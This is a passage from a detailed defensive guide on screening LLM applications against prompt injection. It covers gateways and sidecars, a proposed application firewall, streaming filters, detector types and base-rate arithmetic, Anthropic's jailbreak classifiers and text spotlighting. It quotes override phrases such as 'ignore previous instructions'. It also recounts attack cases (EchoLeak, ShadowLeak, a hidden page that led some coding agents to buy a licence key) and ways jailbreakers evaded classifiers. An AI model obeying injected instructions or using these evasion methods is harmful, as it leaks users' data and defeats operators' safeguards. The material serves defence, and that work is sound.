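Some messages also cross a gateway unchecked. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a product that screens traffic between user and agent, and between the agent and outside models or tools. It screens traffic between user and agent only for agents built with Google's own development kit. Google Cloud also lists types of message that the gateway lets through unscreened, including several forms of streaming. Customers should compare that list with what their applications send, because a network diagram would show all of this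 traffic passing through the gateway but not which messages go unscreened.

A sidecar is a small proxy that runs beside one service and intercepts the service's outgoing calls to models and tools. It can apply local rules quickly, such as removing personal data, and then pass the call to a central gateway for rules that span several services, such as a shared budget. A sidecar can't intercept a tool that works inside the application's process, for example by editing a local file, because the tool makes no outgoing call.

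Code inside the application can check every step, and it has access to facts that are usually unavailable at the other positions, such as who sent the email and who placed the order. It can also let an outside service make the decision. For example, before an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio runs a tool, Copilot Studio can send the proposed inputs, the results of earlier steps and information about the user to a security service such as Microsoft Defender (Microsoft, 2026).

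The checker may use only part of what it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* says that its service receives the conversation but analyses only the tool's name and inputs. The service also can't check what the tool returns, because Copilot Studio calls the service only before the tool runs. If the support assistant ran on Copilot Studio and tried to send an email, the service would analyse only the tool's name, the address and the message, so it couldn't tell whether the recipient owned the order.

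The model's provider reads all its customers' prompts and replies and runs any tools it hosts. It can therefore stop a leak like ShadowLeak, which sent data out from OpenAI's own servers, and compare activity across thousands of accounts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a control designed to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. But a provider doesn't have the company's order records either.

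In the table, "can block" means that the control receives the relevant text or action. It may still fail to recognise the attack.

| Position | Direct injection | Injection in a retrieved document | Harmful tool call | Leak from the provider's servers | Account-wide misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse proxy | Can block if typed on the website | Doesn't receive it | Doesn't receive it | Can't block | Can limit each web visitor |
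| Gateway | Can block | Can block | Can block, but lacks the order records | Can only refuse requests that turn on hosted tools | Can limit all use that passes through it |
| Sidecar | Can block for its service | Can block for its service | Can block calls that leave the service | Can only refuse requests that turn on hosted tools | Can limit its own service |
| Application code | Can block | Can block before the document joins the prompt | Can block, using the order records | Can only leave hosted tools off | Can limit each sender |
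| Model provider | Can block | Can block | Can block its hosted tools, but lacks the order records | Can block | Can compare all accounts |

No position in the table covers everything, so companies usually need more than one. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system for running agents that combines three: a check before each tool call, a proxy between the agent and the model, and code inside applications. The paper says that rules written into the agent's prompt work in about 95 percent of cases. At that rate, an agent would still take about 50 of every 1,000 forbidden actions that came up.

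A company can often run the same check in several places. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that a check on tool calls is equally secure in the application, in a sidecar or in a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the rules stay outside the model's prompt. If the company forgets to route one of those tools through the check, calls to that tool go unchecked in any of the three locations.

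### The Generative Application Firewall

In January 2026, Vendrell Farreny and colleagues proposed combining these scattered controls into one Generative Application Firewall (GAF). They divide its work into five layers:

1. The **network** layer limits the rate of requests and blocks abusive addresses, before anybody has signed in.
2. The **access** layer checks who the user is and which tools and documents that person's role permits.
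3. The **syntactic** layer checks form, such as the length, encoding and format of a message or tool call. It can catch a fragment of SQL or an obfuscated prompt.
4. The **semantic** layer judges the meaning of a single message, and looks for attacks that are recognisable without the rest of the conversation.
5. The **context** layer follows the whole conversation, looking for a user who works towards a forbidden request over several harmless-looking turns, or whose timing suggests a bot. It often needs a second language model, and the paper calls it the hardest part to build.

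The stranger's email asking for another customer's delivery details would pass the network layer because it is a single email, and the syntactic layer because its form is normal. It would probably pass the semantic layer too, because it reads like a routine office request, and the context layer would have no earlier turns to analyse. The access layer could stop the attack, but only if somebody had connected it to the order records. This check is ordinary authorisation, which doesn't require understanding language.

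The firewall works in four phases. In **admission**, before a model or tool runs, it checks identity, rate limits, basic format and tool permissions. In **generation**, it forwards the request and monitors the reply and any tool output as they arrive. In **intervention**, it acts if something breaks a rule. In **post-action**, it logs the decision and updates its record of the conversation for the next turn. An agent has to go through admission again for each tool it calls, because by the intervention phase the tool may already have done something like send an email.

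A GAF can take four actions. It can **block** a request or tool call, or cut off a reply. It can **redact** part of a text, such as somebody else's phone number in a reply that also gives the right order status. It can **redirect** the user to a safe answer or another workflow. It can also **alert** staff without blocking anything.

To measure how much all this slows an application, the paper compares 95th percentiles, the times within which 95 percent of requests finish:

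Δ = p95(t with the GAF) − p95(t without it)

Here t is the time from when the user submits a prompt to when the model's reply begins. If 95 percent of replies begin within 1.8 seconds without the firewall and within 2.1 seconds with it, Δ is 0.3 seconds.

This measure can miss a noticeable delay. Suppose 90 of 100 requests take half a second and the other ten take three seconds. If the firewall adds a second to each fast request and nothing to the slow ones, the 95th percentile stays at three seconds, so Δ is zero. A company should therefore compare medians as well. It also has to time complete replies, because t doesn't include delays from checks made after the reply begins.

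The paper comes from a vendor, NeuralTrust, and reports no experiment, detection rate, false-positive rate or measured Δ. Its rating system awards one star for each fully covered layer. The paper recommends that companies test with simulated attacks but sets no pass mark, so a five-star rating would be a poor guide to how many attacks a product stops.

The paper is also unclear about where the GAF sits. It places the GAF between the user and the application but also has it intercept an agent's tool calls, which don't pass that point. It offers a reverse proxy, a gateway or a sidecar as ways to deploy the firewall, but a reverse proxy can't implement the whole design. The layers are still a useful checklist for questioning a vendor, as long as the buyer also asks where each one would run.

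In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 11, too little to notice in a chat. But the benchmark used a simulated model, and it covered signing in, choosing a model and rewriting the request, but not processing the reply. Sasidharan and colleagues say that the overhead in production varies with the features in use. Routing traffic through a gateway therefore seems to add little delay, and most of the delay would probably come from the detectors a company adds to it.

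### Cloudflare's score for each request

Cloudflare runs reverse proxies in front of a large share of the world's websites, and its WAF can now score prompts. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced the product in March for customers on its Enterprise plan. It processes a message from the chat window in four steps:

1. Cloudflare finds the addresses on the website that have a model behind them. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* says that most of them take more than a second to respond, and 80 percent send data at under 4 kilobytes a second. Cloudflare filters out other slow services, such as QR-code generators.
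2. It extracts the prompt from the request, which has to be in JSON, a common data format. If it doesn't recognise the layout, it scans the whole request. A customer's name in a separate field can then set off the detector for personal data, even though the name never reaches the model.
3. Several detectors check the prompt in parallel for injection, personal data and unsafe topics, so adding a detector needn't add much delay.
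4. Cloudflare attaches the results to the request, and the company's WAF rules decide what to do with it.

The injection score runs from 1 to 99, and a lower score means an attack is more likely, the opposite of the OWASP CRS scores described earlier. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, injection is highly likely at scores below 20, moderately likely from 20 to 49 and unlikely at 50 or more. A company might block prompts that score below 20 and require an extra check for senders of prompts that score from 20 to 39.

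Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that logs prompts scoring below about 40 without blocking them. An administrator then reads the logged prompts, lowers the threshold if too many are harmless or raises it if attacks get through, and switches to blocking once the results look reliable. The administrator should also read a sample of prompts that scored above the threshold, because the rule doesn't log the attacks it misses.

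A reverse proxy can combine this score with other evidence. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks a prompt only if it scores below 30 and the sender also looks like a bot. An ambiguous prompt is more suspicious if it comes from an address that has been probing the login page. A gateway deeper in the network may not have that information.

Cloudflare's injection detector checks only incoming requests, although Cloudflare can separately log sensitive data in replies. Like any reverse proxy, the detector would miss the example company's support emails and any poisoned documents. The launch announcement gives no detection or false-positive rate, so the example company would have to measure both on its own traffic.

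### Replies sent word by word

Chat applications usually stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Streaming makes a reply harder to filter because the customer can read the beginning before the model has written the end. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes six seconds to write. The company can hold the whole reply until it is finished and checked, check it in pieces, or send it immediately and cut it off if something is wrong.

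The gateway product Bifrost takes the first approach when it uses Google's filter on replies. It collects the whole reply before checking it, so the filter has the full context and the customer reads nothing unchecked. But the customer sees an empty window for six seconds, plus the time the check takes.

Amazon's cloud service AWS offers the other two, which *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes. The default synchronous mode holds each piece of the reply until the filter has scanned it. The asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately while the filter scans it in the background, then blocks the rest of the reply if the filter finds a problem. AWS can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode.

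Cutting off a reply may be good enough for a long set of dangerous instructions, because the first sentence alone may be of little use. It's nearly useless against the leak of a customer's address, because an address like "14 Mill Lane" is only 12 characters long and the user may have read it before the scan finishes.

When a filter checks text in pieces, smaller pieces allow faster blocking but require more checks, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which describes a gateway feature that uses the AWS filter. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters per piece. A card number can be split between two pieces, so the filter needs to keep the end of one piece while it checks the next.

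Short pieces also give the detector less to judge. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming detectors often stop harmless replies on sensitive subjects and are weaker against jailbreaks because they can't see the rest of the reply. To address this, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a detector on individual tokens as well as whole replies. It achieved a macro F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, above 0.95 after reading on average the first 18 percent of a reply. The operator sets how many suspicious tokens it takes to stop a reply, and a lower number catches more harmful replies but interrupts more harmless ones. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it and accumulates evidence of risk across tokens.

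*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. The system holds back one sentence while the model writes the next, so the customer should hardly notice a delay after the first sentence. Across five benchmarks, it detected 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe ones. The false-positive rate ranged from about 4.5 percent on one benchmark to 15.2 percent on another.

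Their tests also show why a company shouldn't simply run an ordinary filter on partial replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers with one version for complete replies and a streaming version that screens the user's prompt and then each token of the reply. On Yu and colleagues' streaming benchmark, the version for complete replies wrongly flagged 45 percent of safe replies at some point, compared with 13 percent for the streaming version. But the streaming version detected only 37 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 52 percent for the version for complete replies.

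Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 1 percent false-positive rate and the checks were independent, a harmless 20-sentence reply checked after each sentence would have an 18 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Checks on the same growing reply are related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a vendor's false-positive rate for one check can still be much lower than its rate for a whole reply.

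Email recipients see only the finished message, so the support assistant can hold each email until the checks finish. The application can't run a tool call until the call is complete, so it can check the whole call first. For the chat window, sentence-by-sentence checks seem a reasonable compromise, with complete checks for any reply that draws on customer records. PayPal's gateway takes a similar approach, letting replies stream without an outside check by default and handling them differently only where an application's data-protection policy requires it.

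If the company does cut off replies, Vendrell Farreny and colleagues advise closing the connection properly and documenting what the application will receive. Otherwise the application might mistake the missing text for a network fault and resend the request.

### When the checker stops working

When a detector crashes or responds too slowly, a system that fails open lets requests through, and one that fails closed stops them.

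Copilot Studio fails open by default. It gives an outside security service one second to decide on each tool call, and runs the tool if no answer arrives. An administrator can have it block the request instead. Suppose the support assistant worked this way and made two tool calls for each of its 100,000 emails a day. If half a percent of the checks timed out, 1,000 tool calls would run unchecked every day. An attacker who overloaded the checker could increase that number.

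If the checker fails closed, its faults interrupt every application that depends on it. PayPal reports 99.999 percent availability for its gateway, or about five minutes of downtime a year. At 99.9 percent, the applications behind a gateway would be down for almost nine hours a year.

PayPal sets how each part of its gateway behaves when it fails. If a data-protection check can't finish, or an error occurs while checking who may use a model, the gateway blocks the request. But if the service that collects metrics fails, traffic continues. If a new set of rules fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working set. PayPal also tests new spending limits in a "shadow mode" that records what they would have blocked, so a faulty limit doesn't cut off the whole company.

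Choosing failure behavior case by case seems better than using one setting for everything. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues also recommend safe defaults for sensitive tools, with stricter rules or human review when detectors degrade. The example company could let the chat window keep answering questions about opening hours while its injection detector is down, as long as the application turns off the database and email tools. Failing closed causes little disruption for email, because the application can queue messages for ten minutes and few customers will notice.

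Whoever builds the layer has to choose deliberately whether to forward or refuse a request when a check fails. NeuralTrust's sample code for Cloudflare doesn't handle a failed check, so visitors would get a Cloudflare error page. The guide tells developers to add the missing code and make this choice.

### Whether a company needs a separate layer

The best argument for a separate layer is that it can protect many applications consistently. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues concede that nobody would need a GAF if every application had perfect security, but they point out that developers rush to release products and often lack security expertise. Newfold Digital, which owns several web-hosting brands, told Cloudflare that most of its teams were building their own safeguards and that there would inevitably be gaps.

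PayPal had hundreds of applications in production before it built its current gateway. It placed the new gateway in front of the old service and moved functions across one at a time, so no team had to change its integration. PayPal can now change a rule once for all the applications. If each team had to rotate its own keys, set its own limits and keep its own logs, some would surely do it badly.

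David C of the NCSC argues that safety has to come mainly from the design of each application. He says no product or appliance can fully remove the risk, and warns buyers about any that claims to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI likewise says an "AI firewall", which classifies incoming text as malicious or harmless, doesn't usually catch fully developed attacks. Such a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much any customer can get back.

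OpenAI publishes no detection rates to support its claim about filters, and it has its own agents to promote. But the EchoLeak email did get past Microsoft's classifier, and a filter without access to the order records could easily let the stranger's email through too.

The disagreement is fairly narrow, because much of what a central layer does doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. PayPal's gateway keeps provider keys away from applications, caps spending and records who made each request, and these controls work however an attacker words a prompt. David C himself recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs, and watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. A gateway is a convenient place to collect those inputs and outputs.

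Centralising also creates a new target. PayPal's gateway handles credentials for every provider, so an intruder who took it over could do more damage than one who took over a single application. An outside checker adds a further risk because the company has to send customers' conversations to another supplier, which Microsoft warns may store them in a different region.

Because the example company has only one assistant, it should start with the application's own code, most importantly the check that the person asking owns the order. A gateway becomes worthwhile as the number of applications grows, and the company's coding agents may already justify one.

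## Screen inputs and outputs

The example company can now stop a message, a retrieved document or a reply in its application's own code. For each, it has to choose a detector and set the score at which the application acts. Both choices depend on how common attacks are, because when attacks are rare, a detector that does well in a test can still raise ten false alarms for every attack it catches.

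### Five kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least computing power is a phrase list, which compares each message with patterns such as "ignore previous instructions". An analyst can look up exactly which pattern matched. An attacker can get past the list by rephrasing, and it also flags harmless messages, such as a customer writing "please ignore my previous email".

A similarity detector catches some rephrased attacks. A small model converts each message into a list of numbers, giving messages with similar meanings similar lists, and the software compares the result with stored examples of known attacks. This takes one run of the small model and a database search. The company can add a new attack as soon as it has one example, but an attack unlike any stored example will get through. One malicious sentence in a long email about something else may also get through, unless the software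 splits the email into short passages and checks each one.

A trained classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to output the probability of an attack. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained one on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Such a classifier needs much less computing power than a chat model and can recognise attacks that don't closely resemble any of its examples. Its main weakness is that it may learn to react to particular words instead of to the instructions in the text.

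A general language model can also act as a judge. The developer describes the attack in a prompt and asks the model whether a given text fits the description. A judge needs no training data, can take context into account and can explain its verdict. But every check requires a full model call and adds a delay, and because the judge reads the attacker's text, the attacker can aim an injection at the judge as well.

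The remaining kind reads activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the learned values, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In their tests, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. A company that rents a model through an API can't read its activations, so only the provider or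 a company that runs the model itself can use this method.

### An independent comparison

Many products combine several of these methods. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) compared three open-source tools built by others: LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They wrote an assistant that answers questions about documents and attacked it with prompts meant to make it reveal its system prompt. They compared the tools using 1,000 successful prompts for each of 11 types of attack, along with 1,000 harmless prompts.

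Vigil did best where false alarms have to be rare, and Rebuff did best for average needs. The researchers found a way to evade Rebuff's language-model judge and proposed a fix. Both tools offer a canary word, a random string that the application hides in the system prompt. If the string appears in a reply, the prompt has leaked. Neither tool's version was effective, and the method misses leaks in which the model reveals its instructions without repeating the string.

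These results don't transfer directly to the support assistant. Revealing a system prompt is only one goal of an attack, and the prompts came from the user rather than from a retrieved document. Newer versions of the tools could also change the ranking.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Li and Liu built the NotInject test to measure how often detectors flag harmless text because of particular words. They identified words much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, had a language model write 339 harmless texts containing one, two or three of them, and checked the results by hand. One harmless example is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Four open-source detectors each classified fewer than 60 percent of the texts correctly, when guessing would get 50 percent. The commercial Lakera Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did much better, but missed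 too many real attacks.

To correct the bias in their own classifier, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged was a false positive. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and added them to the training data. The new classifier averaged just over 83 percent accuracy across ordinary harmless text, attacks and NotInject. That was a large improvement, but the classifier was still far too inaccurate to block customers' email without a further check.

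Newer safety classifiers make fewer of these mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.8 percent with one suspicious word to 10.6 percent with three, and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.5 percent. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard had no false positives. But these classifiers look for unsafe content in general, so a perfect score doesn't mean they would recognise an injection. The score may also not carry over to other harmless text. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of ShieldGemma wrongly refused 18 percent of 120 harmless requests from a different collection.

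NotInject is also too small to show that a detector is good enough for heavy traffic. A detector that wrongly flags 0.9 percent of harmless texts would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 339 in NotInject. The company would need about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms to be equally confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, and those texts should resemble its own mail. *CAPTURE* (2025) puts suspicious words into harmless requests about particular subjects, such as films or shares, and the company could do the same with emails like "cancel my last order and disregard the address I gave you".

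Text about attacks causes false alarms too. When Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections, false positives overwhelmed the early results, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to explain them. An assistant that retrieves security bulletins would have the same problem.

### How many alarms are real

If 0.1 percent of the support assistant's 100,000 daily inputs are attacks, it receives 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless inputs a day. A detector that catches 95 percent of attacks and has a 1 percent false-positive rate raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. With a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, it raises about 100 false alarms, and 49 percent of all its alarms are real.

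In general, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches and f is its false-positive rate. With d at 95 percent, the results are:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms if f = 1% | Real alarms if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

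Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. In the original example, a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 999 false alarms, so the share would stay at about 9 percent.

It is hard to know what share of prompts are attacks. In Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious payloads, which are more typical of indirect injection, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 percent of observed prompts in May. That May rate would put the share of attacks in the top row of the table, at ten times the figure in the example.

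However, the vendor counted detections, which include false alarms. The detector in the example flags 1,094 of 100,000 inputs, or 1.1 percent, when only 0.1 percent are attacks. If a detector flags a share q of inputs, the real share of attacks is

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

With q at 1 percent and d at 95 percent, about 0.95 percent of prompts are attacks if the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, and about 0.11 percent are if it is 0.9 percent. Check Point's summary gives neither its detector's false-positive rate nor the number of prompts, so its figure is compatible with either estimate. A constant error rate wouldn't produce a fivefold rise, but the error rate may have risen too if harmless prompts became longer and stranger as customers adopted agents. The figure also covers only long payloads, which excludes attacks like the stranger's short email.

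Google's scans instead counted prompt injections on public web pages. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a 32 percent increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. For planning, a company would do better to have staff read a sample of its own flagged and unflagged email.

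### Setting the threshold

A classifier's score is easy to mistake for the probability that an email is an attack. Attacks made up about 20 percent of Li and Liu's training texts, but they make up 0.1 percent of the example company's inputs. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate for text mixed like that training set, and it gives an email a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. To correct for the rarity of attacks, the company multiplies by the odds of an attack in its own traffic and divides by the odds in the training set:

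9 × (100 / 99,900) ÷ (15,666 / 61,089) ≈ 0.035

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 3.4 percent.

Whether to block an email at 3.4 percent depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless email and M the cost of letting an attack through. Blocking is cheaper when the expected cost of a miss, pM, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p)F. That happens when

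p > F / (F + M)

If a blocked email costs $4 of staff time and a successful attack costs $1,000 on average, the threshold is 0.4 percent, so the company should block the email. If blocking a customer by mistake costs $50 in lost business, the threshold rises to 4.8 percent and the email should go through.

Staff time may set a stricter limit. At 15 minutes per alert, a person who spends five hours a day on alerts can review 20, which allows a false-positive rate of about 0.02 percent. To find the matching threshold, the company can score 50,000 past emails that it believes are harmless and use the tenth-highest score. It then has to check how many known attacks score at least that high. If too many score lower, the company can lower the threshold and choose a response that doesn't require anyone to review the alert, such as drafting a reply with the database and email tools turned off and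 holding it for an employee who would have handled the customer anyway.

### A cheap detector before an expensive one

A language-model judge may be too expensive to run on every input but affordable for the suspicious ones. If a cheap detector costs c₁ per input and passes a share e of inputs to a judge that costs c₂ per input, the average cost per input is c₁ + ec₂. This is less than running the judge on everything as long as c₁ < (1 − e)c₂.

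Suppose the cheap detector catches 99 of the day's 100 attacks but also flags 5 percent of harmless inputs. The judge costs 100 times as much per check, confirms 96 percent of the attacks it receives, and clears 98 percent of the harmless inputs. The cheap detector sends the judge 99 attacks and 4,995 harmless inputs, and the judge flags about 95 of the attacks and 100 of the harmless inputs. That matches the better detector in the base-rate example, at about 6 percent of the cost of running the judge on every input.

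The first detector should have a low threshold, because a false alarm only leads to a second check, while an attack it misses never reaches the judge. The calculation also assumes that the judge doesn't repeat the first detector's mistakes. If both flag harmless text because it contains the word "ignore", the judge will clear far fewer than 98 percent of the false alarms. It is therefore better to pair detectors of different kinds than two similar classifiers. Google's web scan, for example, first searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false positives, according to SecurityWeek.

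### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has built classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has published unusually detailed figures on what the classifiers block and on their drawbacks, although they aren't designed to detect the stranger's email.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then generated questions and answers of both kinds, and the researchers produced more by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They used the results to fine-tune two classifiers. One checks the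 user's prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting answers to all ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 113 reports described an attack that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One attack seemed to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

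The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which makes it useless as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 conversations, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 percent to below 5 percent. Compared with a general model prompted to act as a judge, it blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the human attackers never tested it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The best-known results, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals, therefore come from different systems.

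In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a successor that addressed two weaknesses. The input classifier missed forbidden requests that attackers had split into pieces and scattered through harmless text. The output classifier missed answers written in a disguised form, for instance with harmless names for the chemicals, because it never read the prompt that explained the disguise. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This took 50 percent more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the lighter classifier with a probe.

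In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cost is relative to the older design.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
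| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to the classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because their errors overlapped less. Over a month of real traffic, in a trial that didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. At that rate, the example company would block 50 inputs a day.

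The final system clearly uses less computation, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Attackers found one vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the old design's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Little of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent comes from the new design, since the researchers' rebuilt copy of the old one refused only 0.073 percent. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

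### When to judge the whole conversation

Some attacks are spread across several messages that each look harmless. A visitor to the support chat might ask whether a certain order has shipped, then which town it is going to, then whether the street name starts with M. Each question could come from a worried customer. A detector that checks each message separately will miss that the visitor is piecing together somebody's address.

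Guida and colleagues built a system that uses a separate language model to answer up to four questions about each turn: what the request would actually achieve, whether the user claims an unproven role to get special treatment, whether the conversation is escalating towards something forbidden, and whether the draft reply is harmful. The system blocks the turn if any answer indicates a problem.

On one set of 50 multi-turn attacks, the new system cut the success rate from 30 percent to 2 percent. Llama Guard 3, which checks messages one at a time, blocked only 2 percent of that set. On 50 attacks written by people, 14 percent succeeded against the new system and 38 percent against Llama Guard. But on another multi-turn set, no attack succeeded against either system, so stopping a gradual attack doesn't always require a detector that reads the whole conversation.

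The extra protection takes three or four model calls per turn, and Guida and colleagues measured an 8 percent refusal rate on harmless requests, compared with 3 percent for Llama Guard. The rate may be higher partly because any one answer can block. Averaging risk scores would cause fewer false alarms, but it would hide a single dangerous turn. For example, nine turns with a risk of 0.1 and one with a risk of 0.9 average only 0.18.

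The company can limit the cost by checking the whole conversation only when a cheaper detector flags a turn or when the assistant is about to use the database or email tool. An attacker can open a new chat for each question, so the check must also include the history of the account or email address.

### What to check at each point

A customer's message is supposed to contain instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction is useless for screening it. The detector should look for attempts to change the assistant's rules, claim special authority or access other people's records. The company can set a fairly high threshold for blocking, since most senders are honest.

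Retrieved documents and web pages should rarely contain instructions addressed to an AI system, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging them. The detector has to check the same text the model receives, including parts a person wouldn't notice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two real campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers moved instructions off the visible page or put them in metadata. One page was disguised as documentation for a Python library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, 4 made the payment.

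Tool results need the same check, because outsiders often write part of what a database returns. An order record has an order number and a date, which software can check for the right format, but it may also have a delivery note in the customer's own words. The company can leave the note out unless the assistant needs it, and run the injection detector on any note it includes.

Replies need different checks, mainly for data that shouldn't leave:

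- **Personal data.** Pattern matching finds card numbers and email addresses, and a trained model can find names and postal addresses. The application then has to compare them with the customer's own record.
- **Secrets.** Many API keys and access tokens have a recognisable format. The company can also search replies for exact copies of its own keys, though it's safer to keep keys out of the prompt altogether.
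- **Links and images.** These can carry data out, as in EchoLeak. The application should turn the reply into its final displayed form first and then check every address in it, whatever the link format. The safest rule is to allow only complete addresses that the company has listed, not whole domains.

If the company has fine-tuned the model on old emails, its filter for memorised text belongs here as well.

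### Marking untrusted text

Detectors decide whether text reaches the model, while spotlighting, a group of techniques from Microsoft, changes the text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, as in "Where^is^my^parcel". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

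Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to ignore the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack worked more than half the time. Delimiting cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't reduce accuracy on four standard language tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, though GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers advise against using delimiting alone, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can add them to the text.

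These were simple, fixed attacks on models from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for a current model or against an attacker who adapts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that when Google's team inserted markers every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger phrases. This suggests that marking weakens attacks that use particular wordings more than it teaches the model to treat the text as data.

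Marking text adds little overhead, so it is still worth using. The company can mark retrieved documents and tool results after the detectors have checked the original text. It can't mark the customer's email this way, because the assistant has to act on the requests in it.

### Why no prompt filter can be complete for every model

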